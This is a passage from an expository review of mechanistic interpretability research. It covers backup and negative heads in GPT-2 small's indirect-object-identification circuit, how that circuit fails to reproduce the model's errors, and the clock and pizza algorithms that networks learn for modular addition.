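Copy suppression causes self-repair almost automatically, because removing the name movers on an IOI sentence leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, so they lower the right answer's logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair among later heads to the two negative heads. This figure can't simply be added to the 30% for layer norm, since the 39% comes from one narrow task and the 30% from general text.

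The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so removing the name movers lets them attend to "Mary" and copy it. McDougall and colleagues expected the backup heads to respond to the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary". But when they removed only that part from the backup heads' input, most of the backup heads hardly changed. Some other, still unidentified part of the output must be suppressing them.

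The evidence therefore supports layer-norm rescaling and copy suppression as real mechanisms, but it doesn't explain why training produces heads that compensate for others. Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative idea called iterative inference, in which successive layers refine the same prediction. A later layer that corrects the remaining error would do more when an earlier layer has done less. For the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues suggest that suppression might prevent overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this could be a side effect of copy suppression rather than the reason the head exists.

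### Searching for backups systematically

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the accidental discovery of the IOI backups into a general method. A researcher chooses a primary set of heads to remove, in this case the three name movers, and then scores every other head as follows:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primary set, ablate the same head as well, and measure how much further the output changes.
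3. Subtract the first measurement from the second.

A head that always matters gets a score near zero, as does one that never matters. A high score means that the head matters more once the primary set is gone. To measure a change in the output, Gong and colleagues use

Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token *i*, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, and accordingly contributes nothing here.

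Their argument for removing the primary set first is that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model. The proof uses a small constructed example:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w

Here *w* is a boost to the correct answer, *q* is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are gone, and *b* is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is ablated. When *q* is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant head that doesn't appear in the formula, and the two heads can have the same activation. Any score based only on each head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect must therefore be the same for both. When *q* is 0, the bracket equals *b*, so ablating the backup removes the whole boost, while ablating the irrelevant head still has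 no effect.

This is another form of the OR example. It proves that the problem can occur, but real backups are rarely hidden this well. Gong and colleagues could also find the IOI backups in the intact model by looking for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, or for heads that attend to the correct name from the end of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover either method, because both use more than a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect.

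### What the method found

The baseline figures differ from those in the 2022 study because Gong and colleagues used one sentence template and zero ablation. The intact model's logit difference is 2.57, and removing the name movers lowers it by 0.28, or 11%. Removing the eight backups alone lowers it by 0.30. Removing all 11 heads together lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each head separately (0.67).

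The compensation also involves more than the documented backups. The table shows how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The heads that Wang and colleagues called backups do about half of the repair on this task. Other heads, including the two negative name movers, do the rest.

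Gong and colleagues used ROC-AUC to compare rankings of the 141 remaining heads. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is guessing. Conditional co-ablation scores 0.941, while the best standard method applied to the intact model scores 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for how much they disturb the output, gives about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, rather than on general damage to the model.

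The score of 0.941 overstates the method's precision, since only four of its top eight heads are documented backups. Comparing the model before and after the removal also matters more than the particular formula. An existing gradient method scores 0.938 when used this way, and the two alternatives that need no removal score 0.93 (correlated activity) and 0.96 (attention to the correct name).

Another worry is that Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which favors any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list by searching the intact model for heads that attend and copy like name movers but contribute little. On this list of five heads, their method scores 0.983 and single ablation scores 0.444.

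They also tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, and freezing the method's top eight lowered it by 0.90. The top-eight heads missing from the 2022 list may therefore include real contributors, which wouldn't be surprising given the arbitrary cut-off.

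To test completeness, Gong and colleagues compared how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the full model when the name movers are removed. When the circuit has no backup heads, the two drops differ by 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduces the mismatch to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. This is an improvement, but it concerns only one subset of heads and doesn't show whether the mismatch also shrinks for the greedy subsets that produced scores of up to 3.09. Even on this subset, a low score doesn't mean the right heads have been found. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal gives a lower score of 0.18, although only one of them is a documented backup.

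The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues took eight models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters, removed the four strongest induction heads from each, and then removed ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. In all eight models, this damaged the prediction of repeated text between 1.9 and 22 times as much as removing ten random heads. But removing the next ten strongest induction heads instead did more damage in three of the models, and a standard method applied to the intact model did slightly better on average than conditional co-ablation. Nobody has a verified list of backups for these models, so the test can show that the chosen heads matter, but not that they were dormant.

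### Whether a dormant head belongs in the explanation

The case for leaving the backups out is that on an ordinary IOI sentence the name movers are working, so what other heads would have done without them doesn't explain why the model prefers "Mary". It is also unclear where a list of backups should stop. Removing different heads may bring in different backups, and an account that listed them all could include much of the network.

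However, the IOI backups aren't entirely dormant in the intact model. They contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, more than a fifth of what the name movers contribute. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backups also seemed to help predict the next token. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on one task, and they may be part of the normal mechanism on other text.

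The backups matter even more to anyone who wants to change the model. If someone deleted the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences, the model could still complete them.

An account of how the model handles ordinary IOI sentences can treat the backups as minor contributors, and leaving them out wouldn't make it badly wrong. But a complete account of the mechanism also has to predict what happens when parts are missing, and the 26-head circuit falls well short of that, as the greedy search showed. Adding backups to the list of heads doesn't solve this, because the account also needs to specify when each one matters. Head 10.6, for example, adds 0.07 to the logit difference in Gong and colleagues' intact model and 0.21 once the name movers are removed. To explain that change, researchers would still need to find the signal that normally keeps the head's contribution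 small.

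## Where the name-finding circuit fails: model errors and altered prompts

GPT-2 small occasionally ranks the wrong name above the right one on an ordinary IOI sentence. On most of those sentences, the 26-head circuit ranks the right name higher. Although the circuit does better at the task, this counts against it as an explanation of the model, because it must be missing whatever caused the model's error.

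The standard scores hide the problem because the model rarely makes mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 884 in 100,000 sentences. A rule that always gave the correct name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time without explaining anything about how the model works.

Wang and colleagues write that the benefits of understanding a model's mechanisms include predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and finding and fixing its errors. It seems fair to test their circuit on both, even if it was only meant to explain how the model succeeds.

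### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang and colleagues treat each sentence as a choice between the two names. They ran the full model, divided the sentences into those it got right and those it got wrong, and measured how often a circuit chose the same name as the model in each group. Because there are only two names, if the model is wrong and the circuit chooses differently, the circuit must be right.

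The tests covered the manual circuit from 2022 and three circuits found by the automated search methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. The searches looked for circuits that reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. They didn't explicitly reward correct answers, so they didn't specifically favor circuits that correct the model's mistakes. The table shows the results under mean ablation, on a scale where the full model's faithfulness is 1.

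| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit's 0.956 isn't directly comparable with the original 87%, because Zhang and colleagues subtract the score of an empty circuit and compute the replacement averages from more sentences. The circuit scores well on both measures, but if we combine the two groups in their natural proportions, it agrees with the model on about 98.8% of sentences, slightly less than the rule that always gives the correct name.

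The EAP-IG circuit reproduces the most errors, but it still misses more than half of them, even though it contains about a fifth of all the connections in GPT-2 small.

With resample ablation instead, the manual circuit reproduces 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement with the model on the other sentences falls to 91.2%. A circuit that makes more mistakes of its own will match more of the model's mistakes by chance, and tossing a coin would match half of them. A higher score on errors is therefore an improvement only if the circuit stays accurate on the other sentences.

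The errors could also just be close calls, where any small disturbance might change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers for which the model had preferred one name by a similar margin. They found partners for 805 of the 884 errors. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched the model on 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the paired errors, so close calls explain little of the gap. (They explain more under resample ablation, where the gap shrinks from about 50 percentage points to 31.)

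The circuit seems to lack whatever makes the model get particular sentences wrong. It isn't simply more confident than the model, because a faithfulness score below 1 means that its average preference for the correct name is slightly weaker than the model's.

In a separate experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on errors until they made up half of the search's objective. This raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

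The case against circuits as explanations of errors is strongest for IOI, and the pattern is less uniform on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B on difficult multiple-choice science questions, where errors made up 38.4% of the examples used in the search. A circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain the gap. However, several of the gaps on multiple-choice questions shrink a lot once the margins are matched. On a task about completing the documentation for a Python function, one circuit even reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%).

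### Adding heads until the errors come back

If the circuit misses the model's errors because it omits certain heads, adding those heads should make it reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for a set of such additions, which they call rules. Each rule lets one head operate at one kind of position, such as the correct name or a fixed distance from the end of the sentence. There were 3,574 possible rules across the model's 144 heads. The search rewarded agreement with the model on its errors, and it penalised large sets of rules and any loss of more than half a percentage point on correct answers.

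The search produced 63 rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 sentences not used in the search, including 225 that the model gets wrong. Agreement on those errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

There are two cheap ways to get a similar improvement, and neither comes close:

- Adding the same number of heads at random, with a similar structure, raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. Size alone therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement in a typical case.
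- Giving the repeated name a fixed bonus in the original circuit raised agreement to only 20.4%, when the bonus was set to cost as many correct answers as the extension did.

The extension also improves agreement under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers. The search used mean ablation, so this is good evidence that the added heads contribute to the model's behavior and that the improvement isn't just an artifact of the ablation method.

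The net improvement is only 31 sentences in 26,000, though. The extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. On a further sample of 5,200 prompts, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 points, which exceeds the half-point limit used in the search. The circuit has also grown from 26 combinations of head and position to 89. A reader who wants a short account of how GPT-2 small usually finds the name might reasonably prefer the original.

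### How the model arrives at the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues next examined the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduces. They found two influences that the original circuit leaves out.

The first error comes from the object being given, which the three-step account of the task (list the names, cross out the repeated one, give the one that remains) leaves out. For the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Courtney" than to the correct answer, "Sara". Information related to the object changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney", which alters their output. These heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, so the name movers now attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

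Several patching experiments support this:

1. Zhang and colleagues took the changed part of the S-inhibition heads' output and inserted it into the queries of the name movers in the original circuit, including the backup and negative ones. The original circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 sentences.
2. They replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from "snack", leaving the rest of the sentence alone. This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137.
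3. They repeated the replacement while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, and 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

The third experiment suggests that the object acts mainly but not only through the S-inhibition heads. None of the experiments identifies which property of "bone" matters, so nobody could use this account to predict which objects will cause errors.

The second influence acts at the position of the correct name. Five heads in the first layer write to the residual stream there, and later MLPs transform the result. This changes the keys that the name movers use to find the name. The ordinary name movers then retrieve it less, while the negative name movers retrieve it more and lower its logit. Inserting only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Changing the keys at other positions reproduced none.

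Wang and colleagues had not investigated these keys. They reasoned that the correct name comes so early in the sentence that its keys probably contain little task-specific information, so they concentrated on the queries. That was a sensible way to find the main mechanism, but it missed something that matters when the mechanism fails. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the circuit as duplicate-token heads, but only at the second mention of the repeated name, so the circuit left out another position where they act.

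At least 18 of the errors can come from either influence, since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137. Zhang and colleagues say that they traced one extension of one circuit and that other circuits may fail for different reasons. The extended circuit also fails to reproduce a quarter of the model's errors, and the tracing doesn't cover those. Even so, the errors are hard to dismiss as noise, because many of them have a cause that researchers can find and switch on and off.

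### One object and most of the failures

The choice of object is also the main factor in the results of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which defines failure differently. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and report 79.7% accuracy, compared with 99.3% in the 2022 paper.

This difference is probably due mainly to the scoring. Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one, even if other words have higher logits than both. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write a continuation and require the first word to be the right name. If the model continues "John gave a drink to" with "the", it passes the first test as long as "Mary" ranks above "John", but it fails the second. The correct name has an average probability of only 49% on the original sentences, so we should expect quite a few such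 failures. The prompts also differ. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used four sentence patterns and eight objects, and one of those objects had a large effect on the results.

When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts. With the other seven objects, it failed on 19 of 255. Leaving out the keys would raise the accuracy to 92.5%. The failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93% in all five sets of randomly generated prompts, so the effect isn't an accident of one sample.

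Moghadasi and Ghaderi then looked inside the model for differences between failed and successful prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 24,576 features available just before the ninth layer, 146 differed significantly between the two groups. The feature with the largest difference was labeled as relating to cryptographic keys and was on average 56 times as active in failures as in successes.

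That suggests an appealing story, in which the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and the confusion disrupts the search for the name. But the evidence doesn't support it:

- Removing the feature did not help. Accuracy on the 45 prompts about keys went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
- A simple classifier predicted failures equally well from the residual stream without any features. A randomly chosen failure ranked above a randomly chosen success about 93% of the time in both cases.
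- With different random prompts, other features came out on top. The cryptography feature came first in only one of the five sets.

The feature marks prompts that mention keys. It might respond to the word and play no part in the failure, or the cause might be spread across several features or lie in an earlier layer. Without the prompts about keys, only five features still differ significantly, and only 19 failures remain.

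Whether this is a problem for the IOI circuit depends on which word the model writes instead. The circuit covers only the choice between the two names, so it should account for errors where the model continues "gave the keys to" with "John", but not errors where it continues with "the". The accuracy score counts both as failures. Comparing the logits of the two names on the same 300 prompts would separate them. Without that comparison, the errors that Zhang and colleagues traced are better evidence than the accuracy score that the object affects the choice between names.

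### When both names appear twice

If the original sentences are changed so that both names appear twice, the three-step account predicts that no name will be left to give as an answer, because crossing out the repeated names removes both.

Wang and colleagues used this to construct harder prompts. In a typical one, John and Mary go to the store, the next sentence says "Mary had a good day", and then John gives a bottle of milk to someone whose name the model must supply. As a control, they used similar prompts of the same length in which the middle sentence repeats "John" instead of the correct name, "Mary".

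| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the correct name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

As predicted, repeating the correct name makes the model over 30 times as likely to choose the wrong one, and the control shows that the extra sentence isn't the cause. However, Wang and colleagues concede that the prompts are so simple that someone could have found them without knowing about the circuit.

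But the model still gives the correct name the higher probability more than three-quarters of the time, and the three steps don't explain why it would favor either name. For example, when the usual sentence about the store also mentions that "Mary was happy" before John gives anybody a drink, GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a probability of about 89%.

The damage also depends on how the name is repeated. In an informal experiment in August 2026, the second mention was part of a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Across 128 such prompts, the logit difference was on average only 0.23 lower than on otherwise identical prompts with places such as "Cedar Park". That is about a tenth of the drop Wang and colleagues found, although the change varied widely between pairs. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the correct name fell from 95.4%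 to 94.5%, a difference of roughly one prompt.

The attention patterns help explain why the damage was so small. The duplicate-token heads detected the repetition, putting more than half of their attention at the second "Mary" on the first one, compared with almost none at "Cedar" in the control. But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", so the repetition of "Mary" had little influence on the name movers. In Wang and colleagues' passages, by contrast, the S-inhibition heads attend to both the second "Mary" and the second "John".

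This suggests that the first step of the algorithm is roughly right, but the second is wrong as stated. The model mainly removes the name that the S-inhibition heads attend to, usually the giver's, rather than every repeated name. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand how these heads select the right mention. This gap seemed harmless on the original sentences, where only one name was repeated, but when two names are repeated, the answer depends on which one the heads select.

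The circuit appears to hold up better than the algorithm on the "Mary Park" prompts, because its heads still behave much as Wang and colleagues describe. The evidence for this is limited to attention patterns, since the experiment included no ablation or patching. The circuit's behaviour on the "Mary had a good day" passages is less clear. The S-inhibition heads divide their attention there in a way that never occurs in the original data, and Wang and colleagues left these passages to future work.

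We might not learn much from running the circuit alone on such passages. The circuit keeps the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", so none of the heads that detect repetition can act at the second "Mary". We should therefore expect it to output "Mary", just as it does on the original sentences. Because it leaves out the heads' response to the second "Mary", it would seem to generalise well to prompts that break the algorithm, but it would probably miss many of the cases where that response leads the model to output "John". To test the circuit properly, researchers would need to compare it with the model separately on the passages the model gets wrong, as Zhang and colleagues did for the original sentences.

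### Name order, wording and language

Smaller changes to the prompt can also affect which circuit researchers find. The prompt-specific circuits that Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small depend on the order of the names, but those in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, depend instead on smaller changes in wording. A change that doesn't affect one model's mechanism may therefore affect another's.

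Franco and colleagues also compared circuits for the IOI task in four languages. Many of the same components appeared in each, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, and the circuits differed less between related languages. Whether the mechanism generalises therefore depends on how detailed the explanation is, since a list of heads might transfer from one language to another even if a description of the signals between them does not.

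Something similar may be true of the position signal in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues describe it as information about where the repeated name first occurred. Later work that split the attention layers' outputs into sparse features suggests that the model instead tracks whether a name comes before or after the word "and". Franco and colleagues' automated system labeled one signal "second item in a parallel pair", which fits this idea. Tracking position relative to "and" might also explain why an extra "Mary" later in the text often does little harm, since the pair joined by "and" remains intact.

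The original data can't distinguish between these descriptions, because all 15 templates introduce the two people with "and". In "Mary met John at the store. John gave a drink to", the first "John" still has a position, but no "and" precedes it. If the signal depends on that word, the S-inhibition heads should have less to pass on, and the model would need another way to choose "Mary".

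## Modular addition: the algorithm found in a grokked network and the parts left unexplained

Modular addition is the strongest of the four cases, mainly because researchers can check every possible input. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, so it has only 12,769 inputs (113 × 113), whereas fifteen sentence templates can't show how GPT-2 small handles names in general. Nanda and colleagues worked out which algorithm their network uses, and that finding has held up well. They explained much less about how the neurons carry it out, and later studies found that similar networks can solve the same task differently.

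### Addition as rotation

Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks work the same way with 12, which is why three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network does something similar, but on several circles at once:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
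2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers, using the angle-addition identities:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This equals 1, its maximum, when *c* is correct.
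4. The logit of *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies the network uses.

As a small example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. At frequency 1, the numbers 3 and 5 are at angles of about 154° and 257°. These add up to 411°, or 51° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 1. The table shows the score for each answer.

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
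| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Using all three frequencies increases its lead over every other answer to 3.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

With 113 possible answers, wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one are a bigger problem. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at *k* = 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), and the network needs a third frequency to separate it clearly from the right one.

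### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network with Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six are noticeably present in the embedding, and the rest of the network makes significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights that connect the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine at each of these five frequencies. Subtracting these waves leaves a remainder less than 0.55% of the original size.

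Each of the ten waves has its own set of weights on the neurons, so the researchers could look for the sum by calculating the neurons' contribution to each wave for every input. This contribution should be a multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and this formula explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. At the output, five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits (113 for each input).

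The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the terms for *a* + *b* in the neurons' activations | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
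| Replace the logits with the five cosine terms | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten key directions | 5.27 |

Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network without its ten key directions does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does not raise it.

Several replacements lower the loss by 50 to 80%, but this is a small gain in absolute terms, because a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means that the network gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. The improvements mainly show that the discarded parts weren't needed. They also mean that the formulas describe a tidier network than the real one. This was a fault in the IOI circuit, which gave correct answers where the model made errors. The trained addition network has no such errors to explain, since even one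 wrong answer would raise the average loss far above 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

These tests are stricter than most tests of the IOI circuit, because replacing a neuron with a formula tests a claim about what the neuron computes. But the formulas cover only the 433 neurons that a single frequency describes well, and the experiment left the other 79 unchanged.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed. The identities also appear in an image generator. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained it to read two pictured letters, which stand for numbers, and draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. In the simplest version of the task, with one fixed picture per number, they found the same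 products of sines and cosines inside the network.

### What happens before the sudden improvement

The network trains on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,800. It soon gets all of these right but fails on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbs to nearly 100% only after roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs). This delayed jump is called grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they defined two measures to look for it earlier in training. *Restricted loss* keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, so it shows how well the network would do with the algorithm alone. *Excluded loss* removes those frequencies and is computed on the training pairs, so it shows how much the network relies on memorised answers.

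| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the middle phase, accuracy barely changes, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network is switching from memorised answers to the algorithm, even on the pairs it has already learned. Test accuracy jumps later, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the network doesn't grok.

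This is good support for the explanation because it reveals a gradual change that the ordinary training and test losses don't show. But it works only in hindsight, because the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will occur.

### A second way to add

The angle-addition identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its values by weights that depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *The Clock and the Pizza* by fixing the attention weights so that every head gives the two numbers equal weight. Their network, which adds modulo 59, still learned to answer every problem correctly.

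It did so with an algorithm they call the pizza, not the clock that Nanda and colleagues had found. Both place numbers on circles, but the pizza algorithm then takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all make 4. The first two midpoints lie in the direction of 2 and the third in the direction of 8, on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint.

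In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)]

The MLP doubles the angle, which makes opposite ends of a line equivalent (on the clock face, both 2 and 8 double to 4). The score for answer *c* is then

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the clock algorithm's score. Modulo 7 and at frequency 1, the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair that adds up to 1. The pizza algorithm's score for the right answer is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. When two numbers are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and barely indicates a direction. Other frequencies help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. At frequency 2, for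 example, the first factor for 2 + 6 is 0.90.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by restricting the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy also fell to zero at particular distances between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. A network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on distance.

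"The Clock and the Pizza" reports a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms as the proportions of fixed and ordinary attention vary. Networks with more ordinary attention tend to use the clock, and wider networks need more of it before they switch to the clock. Some networks may use the clock for some frequencies and the pizza for others.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used neither algorithm. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the paper left the algorithms those networks used for future work. The experiment deliberately included many unusual attention settings, so 34% isn't an estimate for ordinary transformers. Still, finding rotations in one network is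 weak evidence about another with a different design.

### How the neurons double an angle

Neither account so far explains how a layer of ReLU neurons performs the step assigned to it. Each neuron in these networks takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Nanda and colleagues identified the waves that enter and leave this layer, the MLP, and Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input to establish that it doubles angles.

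The gap matters for the original network because its attention heads do only part of the multiplying. Two of the four heads form the necessary products, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The attention weights of the other two cancel out, so together these heads pass on the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* without multiplying them. The MLP must therefore form most of the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42. It seems to start from the sum of two points on a circle, as in the pizza algorithm, so the standard example of the clock algorithm may partly use the pizza algorithm. Fixing all four heads' attention at one half would test this. If the idea is right, the signals at 14, 41 and 42 should survive while those at 35 and 52 weaken.

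The best explanation of the neurons comes from networks with fixed attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one that adds modulo 59 and has 512 neurons. They found three regularities:

- Each neuron mostly reads and writes a single frequency.
- Every neuron has a preferred direction on the circle, given by an angle φ, and the wave it adds to the logits is shifted by almost exactly 2φ.
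- The preferred directions of the neurons at a given frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

If we leave out the factor for the distance between *a* and *b*, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency, neuron *i* contributes an amount proportional to

ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φᵢ)] × cos(*wc* + 2φᵢ)

Adding up many such terms with evenly spaced angles is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

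∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where φ runs once around the circle. The angle doubles because ReLU cuts off the negative half of a wave. What remains is a mixture of waves, including one at twice the original frequency. The output weights pick out that wave, and the others cancel when the neurons are added together.

This explains how the layer can compute something that no single neuron does. With a finite number of neurons, the network's sum differs from the integral by 3 to 5% on average. Yip and colleagues also used the weights to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the error without running every input. This approach is related to the use of formal proofs to measure understanding. The limit is between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the weights,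 but this one is more than ten times the actual error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of the integration, particularly of how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel.

The pattern is common but far from universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks of this design. In 100 of them, every neuron wrote the same main frequency that it read, apart from a few neurons with no main wave. In 78 of those 100, the doubling of φ also held closely at every key frequency.

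They also found that a network's outputs can be misleading evidence of its algorithm. Their network has fixed attention and neurons that double angles, yet the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86%. This happens because most neurons also carry a small wave at twice the main frequency. The extra wave supports the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weakest, so it makes the logits look more like a clock's. Zhong and colleagues had noticed similar pairs of circles but thought the second circle contributed little to the final predictions.

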